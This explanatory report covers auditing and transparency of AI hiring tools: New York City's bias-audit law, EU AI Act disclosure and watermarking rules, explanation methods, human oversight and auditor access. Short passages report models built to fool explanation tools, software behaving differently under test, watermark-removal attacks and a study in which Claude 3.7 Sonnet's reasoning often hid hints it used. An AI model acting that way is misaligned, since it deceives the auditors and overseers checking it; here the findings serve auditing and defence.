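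Real data can mislead as well, because a vendor may pool figures from many customers. Suppose one employer selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.60. The vendor's other customers select 400 of 800 men and 400 of 800 women. The pooled ratio is 0.92, and the first employer may post it on its website if it contributed its own data. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it. They also found apparently identical results on several employers' websites.

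People often drew overly strong conclusions from these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from any bias, but the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools on various standards even where demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the team found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

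### A summary that outsiders can check

An employer can avoid most of these problems without waiting for a better law. For the warehouse example, a more useful summary might read:

- Tool and period: CV scorer 3.2, in use since 12 January; applications from January to June.
- Data: all 2,000 of this employer's own applicants for warehouse jobs; no pooled or invented data.
- Cut-off: 60 out of 100 throughout.
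- Men: 1,000 applied, 500 selected.
- Women: 800 applied, 360 selected.
- Sex not stated: 200 applied, 90 selected.
- Impact ratio for women: 0.90; 0.82 to 0.99 allowing for chance; 0.73 to 1.12 allowing for the 200.
- Action: the head of recruitment reviewed the result on 14 July, kept the tool in use and ordered a check of the CVs of 50 rejected women.
- Previous results: link to last year's summary.

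Race, ethnicity and the combinations would follow in the same format. The two ranges cover different sources of uncertainty, so the total uncertainty is somewhat wider than either range. The line on action follows a recommendation by Gerchick and colleagues that employers disclose who reviewed an audit and how they make decisions about it. The link to earlier results matters because some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address, overwriting the previous one.

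Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers file every audit with the regulator, which would keep the audits in one public, machine-readable database. No single employer can arrange that. Such a database would have saved the team hundreds of hours of searching and made it obvious when a company changed or removed a result.

### Enforcement so far

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had also not followed its own enforcement workbook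 or consulted the city's technology office.

Complaints were also a poor source of cases. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% never reached DCWP. The agency received only two complaints about such tools during the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The law's design also makes complaints unlikely. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who never received a notice may not know that a tool was used.

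The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints, staff training and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, tell employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, so they have an interest in giving that advice.

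There is still little sign of enforcement of Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in June 2025. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), given to the City Council in May 2026, lists many of his agency's recent cases, including some against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees and a used-car dealer, but none under Local Law 144. No later case appears to be public.

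This could change. Levine told the Council that the agency's authorised headcount had reached a record 561, though only 409 posts were filled. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October 2026 report in a newspaper for city workers, says Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from a law firm, names algorithmic decision-making as an area of scrutiny and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office within the agency to handle complaints and recommend enforcement.

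### An audit that companies acted on

*Gender Shades* (2018), an earlier audit with no legal force, was followed by much clearer changes. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The systems made few mistakes with lighter-skinned men and many with darker-skinned women.

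Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding two companies, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions and narrowed the gaps between groups. Amazon and Kairos, the two newcomers, had error rates closer to those the other three had started with, which suggests that being named made a difference. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too. The companies also knew which photographs the auditors used and could have tuned their systems to similar ones, and five companies are a small sample.

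Several differences from Local Law 144 could explain the contrast. Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to test, while New York employers decide whether the law covers them. Buolamwini and Gebru also gave every system the same photographs, so a reader could rank the companies. Two employers' bias audits may cover different jobs, periods and cut-offs, which would make any ranking of them meaningless.

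*Gender Shades* also used a measure that was harder to dispute than an impact ratio. A system that labels a woman as a man has made a mistake, whereas an impact ratio of 0.78 can have several causes. The companies named in the paper could retrain their own models, but an employer that publishes poor audit results usually has to ask its vendor to fix the system.

We can't tell which of these mattered most, because the two cases differ in all of them. The *Gender Shades* method would also be difficult to copy for hiring. Anyone could pay to send photographs to those systems, but an outsider usually can't buy access to an employer's CV tool. If vendors or a regulator gave them access, researchers could send invented CVs with different names to many vendors' tools and publish a ranking. That would provide the named, comparable results that Local Law 144 lacks.

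### What later laws changed

Later laws have mostly not copied New York City's combination of a compulsory audit and published figures. The Illinois ban on discriminatory hiring AI covers more characteristics than sex and race but doesn't require an audit, so applicants there have stronger protection on paper than those in New York City, but less information.

The EU AI Act closes two of the gaps. The vendor, which can repair the model, must check it for bias, however much weight the employer gives the score. Regulators can demand the test results, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish impact ratios. A rejected applicant in Paris will therefore be able to find out less about the CV tool's record than one in New York whose prospective employer obeys the law there.

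Firms in California have a different reason to test, because civil rights regulations in force since October 2025 make anti-bias testing, or its absence, relevant when an applicant brings a discrimination claim. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the rules for the state's employers as increasingly complex. The regulations also require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years, so the CV vendor's twelve-month retention period for logs would be too short for a customer in California.

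Federal pressure to test for discrimination is falling. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a June 2026 memo arguing that enforcement against disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, contradicts the main federal law on employment discrimination. If federal agencies follow that view, an impact ratio below 0.8 will rarely lead them to open a case, though states, cities and private claimants can still act on one. Mills also describes a lawsuit against the software company Workday over whether applicants can bring discrimination claims against the vendor of a hiring tool. If they can, vendors will also have a reason to check for low ratios before a claimant finds one.

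## Informing operators, users and the people affected

A recruiter who uses the CV tool needs to know when to distrust a score. An applicant who types questions into its chatbot needs to know that no human is answering, and a rejected applicant needs to know why they were rejected and whether the tool misread something. Standards and guidelines are often vague about who should learn what. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency* (Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues) compared seven documents, including the AI Act. Almost all required transparency, but they differed considerably on what to disclose and to whom.

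EU law gives each group separate rights. The dates below are for a hiring tool.

| Audience | What they are owed | Who owes it | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators, such as recruiters | Instructions for use and a system they can oversee (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14) | Provider | From 2 December 2027 |
| Users, such as applicants in a chat | Notice that they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | Provider | Since 2 August 2026 |
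| Anyone who sees generated content | Machine-readable marks (Article 50(2)) | Provider | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems sold before August |
| Viewers and readers | Labels on deepfakes and some texts (Article 50(4)) | Deployer | Since 2 August 2026 |
| People subject to a decision | Notice that a high-risk system is involved (Article 26(11)) | Deployer | From 2 December 2027 |
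| People subject to a decision | Explanation of the system's role (Article 86) | Deployer | In effect from 2 December 2027 |
| People subject to an automated decision | Meaningful information about its logic (GDPR, Article 15) | Controller | Since May 2018 |

As with the incident-reporting rules, it is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply to hiring tools, but both probably have no effect on them until December 2027.

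The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the exemption for tools sold before that date doesn't extend to Article 50.

### Instructions a recruiter can use

Article 13 requires instructions that state the tool's accuracy and explain what the tool is for, what could make it less accurate, how to interpret its output and how to oversee it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for specific groups. The instructions must include the levels of robustness and security that the vendor tested, so the employer doesn't have to rely on its contract alone for those figures.

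An instruction such as "use the score alongside your professional judgement" doesn't specify what a recruiter should do. A more useful instruction, with invented figures, would be "Open every scanned CV that scores below 60. In our tests, the tool scored 14 of 100 such CVs at least ten points too low."

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to overrule or stop the tool, understand its limits, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires that they have competence, training and authority. Neither article requires proof that overseers catch errors.

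### Telling people they are talking to a machine

The CV tool needs the notice in Article 50(1) only if it includes a component that interacts with applicants, such as a chatbot. The vendor must then build the notice into the tool.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, one prominent notice before the conversation starts is usually enough to tell people that they are talking to AI, but the chatbot must also disclose this whenever someone asks. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a general statement that services on a website use AI. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" is too ambiguous. If the vendor adds an agent that emails applicants to arrange interviews, the agent has to disclose that it is AI and that it acts for the employer.

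Notice is not required where it is obvious that the person is interacting with AI. This exception can cover an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. A vendor should not rely on it for applicants, because they are members of the public and some have disabilities or little experience of AI. Notice is also unnecessary if a recruiter uses AI to draft an email but properly reviews and sends it.

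The guidelines don't bind the courts, but national authorities are likely to start from them.

From December 2027, the employer will also have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, much as New York City employers already must. The employer can combine this notice with the chatbot notice in one message.

### Marks for machines and labels for people

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. The guidelines exclude short sequences of numbers or letters, so a score of 41 needs no mark. They also exclude internal systems that extract and structure data, unless those systems summarise it. The rule may therefore apply to a vendor's tool if the vendor adds a written summary of each applicant.

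Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. A realistic generated video of warehouse staff in a job advert could count as a deepfake even if none of the people exist. AI-written text needs no label if a person has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Firms can show compliance by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have judged the code adequate. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories for the providers' part, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 192 for the deployers' part. Firms that don't sign have to convince each authority that their own methods work.

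For most content, the code requires two kinds of mark because no single technique is good enough. One is signed metadata. The generating program adds a statement to the file's metadata that the content is AI-made, then signs the statement with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the statement and whether anyone has changed it since. C2PA is an industry standard for recording where content came from. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, considers it the only technology that meets the code's criteria.

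Signed metadata is easy to verify, but it is also easily lost because screenshots don't preserve it and many websites strip it from uploads. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. Viewers therefore can't infer where a picture came from when its metadata is missing. When the metadata is present, a valid signature proves who signed it but doesn't prove that the information in it is true.

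The other mark is a watermark, a pattern within the content that people don't notice. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known method for text in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, here in equal halves, and makes the model more likely to choose a green one. Someone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens, which make up about half of any unmarked text.

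Suppose the nudge raises the green share to 70%.

| Text | Green tokens | Chance that unmarked text has at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, as generated | 140 | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| 200 tokens, after rewriting destroys half the pattern | 120 | About 3 in 1,000 |
| 20 tokens, as generated | 14 | About 6 in 100 |

A detector that flagged every 200-token text with 120 or more green tokens would wrongly flag about 300 of every 100,000 human-written texts of that length. This is why the code exempts very short text and treats watermarks in free-form text, such as a chat reply, as less reliable. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is its only mark. The code requires one in free-form text above 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, and lets providers restrict the detector to verified experts.

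Image watermarks survive more editing, but determined attackers can remove them. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner presented UnMarker, an attack that needs no access to the detector. It reduced the best detection rate among the schemes they tested to 43%. People who run an open model on their own computers may also be able to switch off the watermarking code. Marks are therefore better at identifying content from people who aren't trying to hide its origin than content from fraudsters.

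Detection is also difficult in practice because each company's detector finds only its own watermark. Google combines C2PA metadata with its own watermark, SynthID (Massin, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, 2026). Signatories to the code have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a shared way to detect watermarks (DLA Piper, *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency*, 2026). Until then, someone checking a suspicious picture may have to try several detectors.

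Deployers can use a free EU icon made of the letters "AI" as the visible label. DLA Piper lists the main placement rules: near the headline of a text, in a top corner of an image, and as a spoken statement at the start of audio. Long videos should repeat the label for people who join late.

### What labels do to trust

Disclosing the use of AI tends to reduce trust. In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people learned that someone had used AI for their work. Students' trust was 16% lower in a professor who used it for grading, and clients' trust was 20% lower in a graphic designer who used it. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. Until a competitor's applicants find out that it uses a CV tool, an employer that tells its own applicants about the tool may therefore look worse than that competitor.

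Telling people that AI wrote a message does little to protect them from being persuaded by it. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the participants given a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds.

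Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false".

These were single exposures in online surveys, and people may respond differently once they see labels every day. But the results don't support the idea that a label, which shows only how content was made, helps readers separate good content from bad.

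### What a rejected applicant can ask

An applicant can already use Article 15 of the GDPR to ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too weak. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that rating.

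The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. It could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. National law can't rule out access in advance.

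The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself when a lender drew strongly on it. If recruiters reject everyone who scores below 60 without opening their CVs, the same reasoning is likely to apply to both the employer and the vendor, even if the employer argues that its recruiters make the final decision.

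Article 86 of the AI Act will fill part of the gap, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. People will be able to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision affects them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer that deploys a tool has to answer but may not know how the tool works, so its contract should oblige the vendor to supply the explanation.

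### Two ways to explain a score

Suppose a simple version of the CV tool gives 2 points per year of experience and 3 per matched skill, with a pass mark of 20. An applicant with 4 years and 3 matched skills scores 2 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 17 and fails.

Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs, and the result depends on the baseline. Measured from zero, 8 of this applicant's points come from experience and 9 from skills. If the average applicant has 5 years of experience and 4 skills, and so scores 22, this applicant scores 5 points below average, 2 because of experience and 3 because of skills. Skills are the applicant's main strength when measured from zero but their main weakness when compared with the average. Both attributions are correct, so an explanation has to include its baseline.

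A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome. This applicant would have reached 20, a pass, with one more matched skill or another year and a half of experience. The vendor should mention the skill first, since the applicant may already have it but have left it off the CV, or the PDF reader may have missed it. The court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* said this kind of explanation could be enough.

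A letter to the applicant might contain:

- Result: 17 points; the pass mark was 20.
- What the tool found: four years of warehouse work; stock control, packing and first aid.
- What would have changed the result: one more skill from the advert, such as a forklift licence.
- Human role: a recruiter read the CV on 12 March and agreed with the rejection.
- Mistakes: reply within 30 days if the tool has missed something, and a different recruiter will check.

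The list of what the tool found is probably the most valuable part of the letter, because only the applicant can immediately spot errors in it. The letter should not promise an interview next time if the applicant gains another skill, since the employer may raise the pass mark.

The simple formula allows exact explanations because each input adds its points regardless of the other. If the tool adds 4 bonus points for having both at least 4 years of experience and at least 3 skills, the applicant scores 21, but the bonus belongs to neither input alone. Counting experience first gives 8 points for experience and 13 for skills. Counting skills first gives 12 for experience and 9 for skills. A common solution, the Shapley value, averages over every possible order, which gives 10 for experience and 11 for skills.

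With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations to evaluate, so programs usually test a sample of them. They also have to substitute a value for each "removed" input, which can create unrealistic cases, such as a CV with twenty years of experience and no jobs. Other methods fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour on inputs close to one applicant's. All of these methods give approximations for a complex model, and two of them can give different explanations of the same score. A search for counterfactuals may also miss the smallest change that would alter the result, or suggest an absurd one.

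An unscrupulous vendor can design a model to produce misleading explanations. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial examples that two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, use to test a model, so the explanations hid the discrimination. An auditor should therefore also compare selection rates, and not accept attributions as evidence of fairness.

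A language model can also generate reasons for a score, but these may not reflect what produced it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. The vendor should check generated reasons by changing the CV. If the tool attributes a low score to a missing forklift licence, adding the licence should raise the score.

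### What firms promise to explain

Companies' own promises focus on their customers. The Aalto University study *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems* (Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues, 2022) analysed the published AI ethics guidelines of 16 organisations in Finland, including banks, software firms and public bodies. Fourteen had guidelines on transparency, and 13 of those covered explainability.

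Seven organisations promised explanations to customers and four to users. Only one wanted to explain the system's purpose to people it might affect directly or indirectly. The customer for a hiring tool is the employer, so a vendor could keep a typical promise to customers without telling job applicants anything.

Five organisations promised to explain the data they used, and four promised to explain the inputs and outputs. Two mentioned the system's limitations, which a recruiter most needs to know. Balasubramaniam and colleagues point out that guidelines may not reflect what a firm does. These guidelines also predate the AI Act and the wide use of language models.

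Their template for writing requirements is still useful. It specifies who receives the explanation, what it covers, who gives it and in what situation. A vendor could fill it in like this: "As a rejected applicant, I want the recruiter to tell me which of my skills the tool found, when I ask about my result." This requirement is specific enough to test, unlike a promise to be open about AI.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

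Explanations improve decisions less than their supporters hoped. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Giving people explanations made no significant difference.

An average can hide what happens when the AI is wrong, which is the case that matters for oversight. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) had 457 hospital clinicians diagnose patients from written cases and X-rays. Some clinicians saw sound AI predictions and others systematically biased ones. Half the clinicians also received heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

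| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Sound prediction | +2.9 |
| Sound prediction with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 |
| Biased prediction with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to biased predictions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of them highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the disease, but most clinicians still followed the prediction.

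Explanations can help if they make checking easier than doing the task from scratch. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. On hard mazes, explanations that made a wrong answer easy to spot reduced over-reliance. For the CV tool, this favours reasons that link to a line in the CV. A recruiter can check "no forklift licence found" against the CV in seconds, but can't check a bar chart of influences.

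### Whether reviewers correct the tool

In a discouraging study of hiring, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. Most real recruiters have more experience and more at stake than these volunteers, so they may respond differently.

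Professionals don't reliably do better. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. In an earlier experiment with 181 recruiters, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that those given a better AI put in less effort and judged CVs less accurately than those given a worse one. Improving a tool may therefore weaken the oversight meant to catch its remaining mistakes.

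People sometimes correct a system's errors when they have their own information about the case. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a US child welfare hotline where a software fault had produced wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had grounds for disagreeing because they had spoken to the callers and could look at case records, whereas a recruiter who sees only a ranked list has no such information.

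Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice can also help. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that measures like this reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. The vendor could hide the score until the recruiter has given a quick rating. Doing this for only some CVs, perhaps one in five, would mean the tool still saves time.

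### Records that show oversight was real

A signed statement that a human reviewed every decision is weak evidence. The employer can collect better evidence from the tool's logs and occasional tests.

| Record | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Whether the recruiter opened the CV, and for how long | 80 rejections in four minutes |
| The recruiter's own rating of a random sample, before seeing the score | Ratings nearly always move to match the score |
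| Overrides in both directions, with reasons | The same phrase every time |
| Planted errors, mixed with correct rankings | Few errors caught, or many correct rankings overruled |
| Training, workload and authority of each overseer | Nobody on shift may suspend the tool |

The test in the fourth row needs correct rankings as well as planted errors, because otherwise a recruiter who overruled everything would get a perfect score. The size of the test determines how precise the result is. If recruiters catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 71%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 80%, the employer needs them to catch at least 87 of the 100.

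These records also affect applicants' legal rights. If the log shows that a recruiter studied the CV and sometimes disagreed with the tool, the employer can credibly argue that a person made the decision. If the log shows that CVs went unopened, the rejected applicant has good evidence that the decision was automated, and so a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

The logs are also personal data about the recruiters, so the employer should tell them what it records. It should keep the results of planted-error tests out of pay reviews, because recruiters may otherwise start overriding scores just to look attentive.

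## Choosing who checks the claims and what they may see

The vendor of the CV tool now has a file of claims, test results and logs, but its own staff produced almost all of it. An employer that wants a second opinion can choose from several kinds of check, though some of the most official-looking ones don't examine the claim the employer cares about.

### Six kinds of check

The table runs roughly from least to most independent.

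| Check | Who pays | What the checkers examine | What the vendor may say afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Vendor | Whatever management allows | "Our own auditors checked this" |
| Provider's conformity assessment | Vendor | Quality management and the technical file | "We declare that this tool meets the AI Act" |
| Assessment by a notified body | Vendor | The same, with further tests if needed | "An officially designated body assessed this system" |
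| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Vendor | How the organisation manages AI | "Our AI management system has a certificate", within a stated scope |
| Commissioned outside audit | Vendor or employer | Whatever the contract specifies | What the auditor concluded, for the version tested |
| Uninvited research | Universities, charities, news organisations | Whatever outsiders can reach | Nothing by right, though it can cite a good result |

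Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. A team that reviews its own work gets 0, and a second team in the same reporting line gets 1. A separate organisation gets 2 if the audited firm pays it, which is how most outside audits of algorithms work today. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the audited firm appoints and pays it, and it has enforceable rights of access.

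On that scale, notified bodies and certifiers score no more than 2. University researchers don't take the vendor's money, but they have no right to see anything. An employer could reach 3 by hiring the auditor itself, under a contract that obliges the vendor to cooperate. Even then, an employer that already uses the tool has its own reasons to want a good result.

Readers can't tell from the phrase "third-party audit" who paid for the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses the term only for audits by people the audited organisation did not hire, such as regulators and journalists. ISO (2025) classes certification as a third-party activity, although the certifier's client normally pays for it.

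The AI Act will require only one check of the CV tool before sale, and it is among the least independent because the provider does it. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the legal text, sets out the steps. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and compares the technical file with the Act's requirements. It also checks that its development process and monitoring after sale match the file, then signs the EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

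Those steps allow the developer who ran the fairness test to approve it too. The CE mark on this tool will mean that the vendor declares it compliant, so advertising the tool as "EU approved" would mislead customers.

Internal audits can be stricter if the auditors report to the board and may look at anything. Outsiders seldom give them much weight, partly because firms rarely share the results, as Verma and colleagues point out. Internal audits are most useful for finding failures before somebody else does.

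### Which systems need a notified body

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products. The table combines the official text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page with *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, an unofficial guide that covers the 2026 amendment.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice, critical infrastructure | Provider |
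| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| Biometrics in other cases | Notified body |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product specifies, often a notified body |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* lists the cases in which a provider of biometric systems needs a notified body, including those where no harmonised standard exists or the provider has applied only part of one. The Commission can issue "common specifications" to fill gaps in the standards. The only published standard covers quality management, so for now these providers should expect to need a notified body.

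The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file. Under Annex VII, it can demand more tests, or run its own if the provider's are inadequate. It gets access to the model only when other means have failed. VDE, a German engineering association, says a planned standard, prEN 18285, will specify the types of evidence needed for each requirement. Providers can usually choose their notified body, but if police, immigration authorities or EU institutions will use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

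### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Private certification bodies issue these certificates. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has added requirements for them to the general rules for certifying management systems. The final draft from ISO includes these:

- The certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.
- It may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments.
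- It may point out room for improvement, but it may not recommend specific solutions.
- Its staff need knowledge of AI methods, the relevant law and the client's business. A team can combine these skills, since one person may not have them all.
- It needs insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

The draft adds that this insurance isn't product liability, so it isn't there to compensate an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected.

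An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that the organisation has a working system for managing AI. Suppose the vendor's policy requires the head of product to review the impact ratio every quarter, and the minutes show four reviews. If the ratio was 0.70 each time and the head of product accepted it for a documented reason, a certifier could still find this in order, because the standard sets no limit on the ratio.

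To certify the tool itself, the vendor would need a product scheme under ISO/IEC 17065. Such a scheme can reuse the management certificate to avoid duplicate work, but it also needs requirements for the product. An employer should also check the management certificate's scope, because a vendor with two products may have certified only the unit that makes the other product.

### What each level of access can support

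Cen and Alur argue that every auditor needs at least query access, meaning the ability to submit chosen inputs and see the outputs. Query access keeps the code and training data secret and lets auditors use the same test on different models. It can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

| Access | Claims about the CV tool it can support | What remains unknown |
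|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Layout changes rarely move the score; qualified applicants score above 60, if the auditor brings CVs with reliable ratings | Whether employers use the same version; how real applicants fared |
| Model internals, such as weights, token probabilities and training code | The model doesn't reveal whose CVs trained it; the training code adds the promised noise | Whether staff follow procedures |
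| Documents, logs and staff | The impact ratio is at least 0.9 in live use; logs hold no names; recruiters catch planted errors; the vendor can trace every score to a version | Whether the records are true, unless the auditor tests some of them |

An auditor with query access could send pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name. If the scores match, the name alone has no effect in those CVs. The tool might still have an impact ratio of 0.70 because it penalises career breaks, which more women than men have. To check the vendor's claim about the ratio, the auditor would need employers' records of real applicants.

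Query tests also depend on the tool behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars' software behaved differently during emissions tests. To guard against this, an auditor can mix test CVs with ordinary applications and compare the hash of the model file in use with the hash in the version register.

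The auditor also has to decide what to presume when the evidence is inconclusive, as it might be if the vendor's robustness test found 15 flips among 2,000 CVs. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which this choice works like the burden of proof in court.

If the auditor presumes the tool meets its 1% limit, those 15 flips don't justify failing it. Even 25 wouldn't, because a tool with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce at least that many about 15% of the time. But if the vendor has to prove compliance, 15 flips are too many, because the 95% upper bound on the true rate is above 1%. A vendor that bears the burden of proof also has good reason to grant more access, because missing evidence counts against it.

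Giving auditors more access doesn't guarantee a better audit. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) gave a small language model different kinds of evidence and had it write 600 reports on 60 policy passages. Reports based on data from inside another model cited 10.13 pieces of evidence on average, compared with 3.87 for reports based on notes and extracts from the passage. But human reviewers rated the claims in the reports based on internal data as less well tied to the text, at 3.25 out of 5 compared with 4.52.

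Yoo then supplied internal data that belonged to a different passage, and the model cited almost as much of it. Of those 60 reports, 39 reached largely correct conclusions but seriously misused evidence, and only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. Human experts or stronger models might do better, and interpreting policy text differs from testing a CV tool. Still, a long appendix of model internals is a poor sign of quality unless somebody has checked that each item supports the claim beside it.

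### Proving a result without revealing the model

Vendors resist deeper access because the model is valuable and the CVs are personal data. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct while keeping some of its inputs secret. For the CV tool it might work like this:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment to the weights of version 3.2. This is a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them.
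2. It rewrites the scoring as a circuit, C, made of additions and multiplications. Look-up tables handle steps that don't fit this form.
3. The auditor supplies test CVs, x.
4. The vendor returns the scores, y, with a proof that it knows secret weights, w, that match the commitment and satisfy C(x, w) = y.
5. The auditor checks the proof with a much shorter calculation and never sees w.

A vendor that secretly used a different model would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof. The vendor could also keep the applicants' data secret by committing to a table of applicants and proving only that the impact ratio calculated from it is at least 0.9. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe an earlier system that checks fairness measures from encrypted entries on a public board and works with more than 1,000 participants.

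The proof covers only the computation. It can't show that the table includes every applicant, that the recruiters' ratings were sound or that 0.9 is a suitable threshold. It also can't show that employers receive scores from the committed model, unless those scores come with their own proofs.

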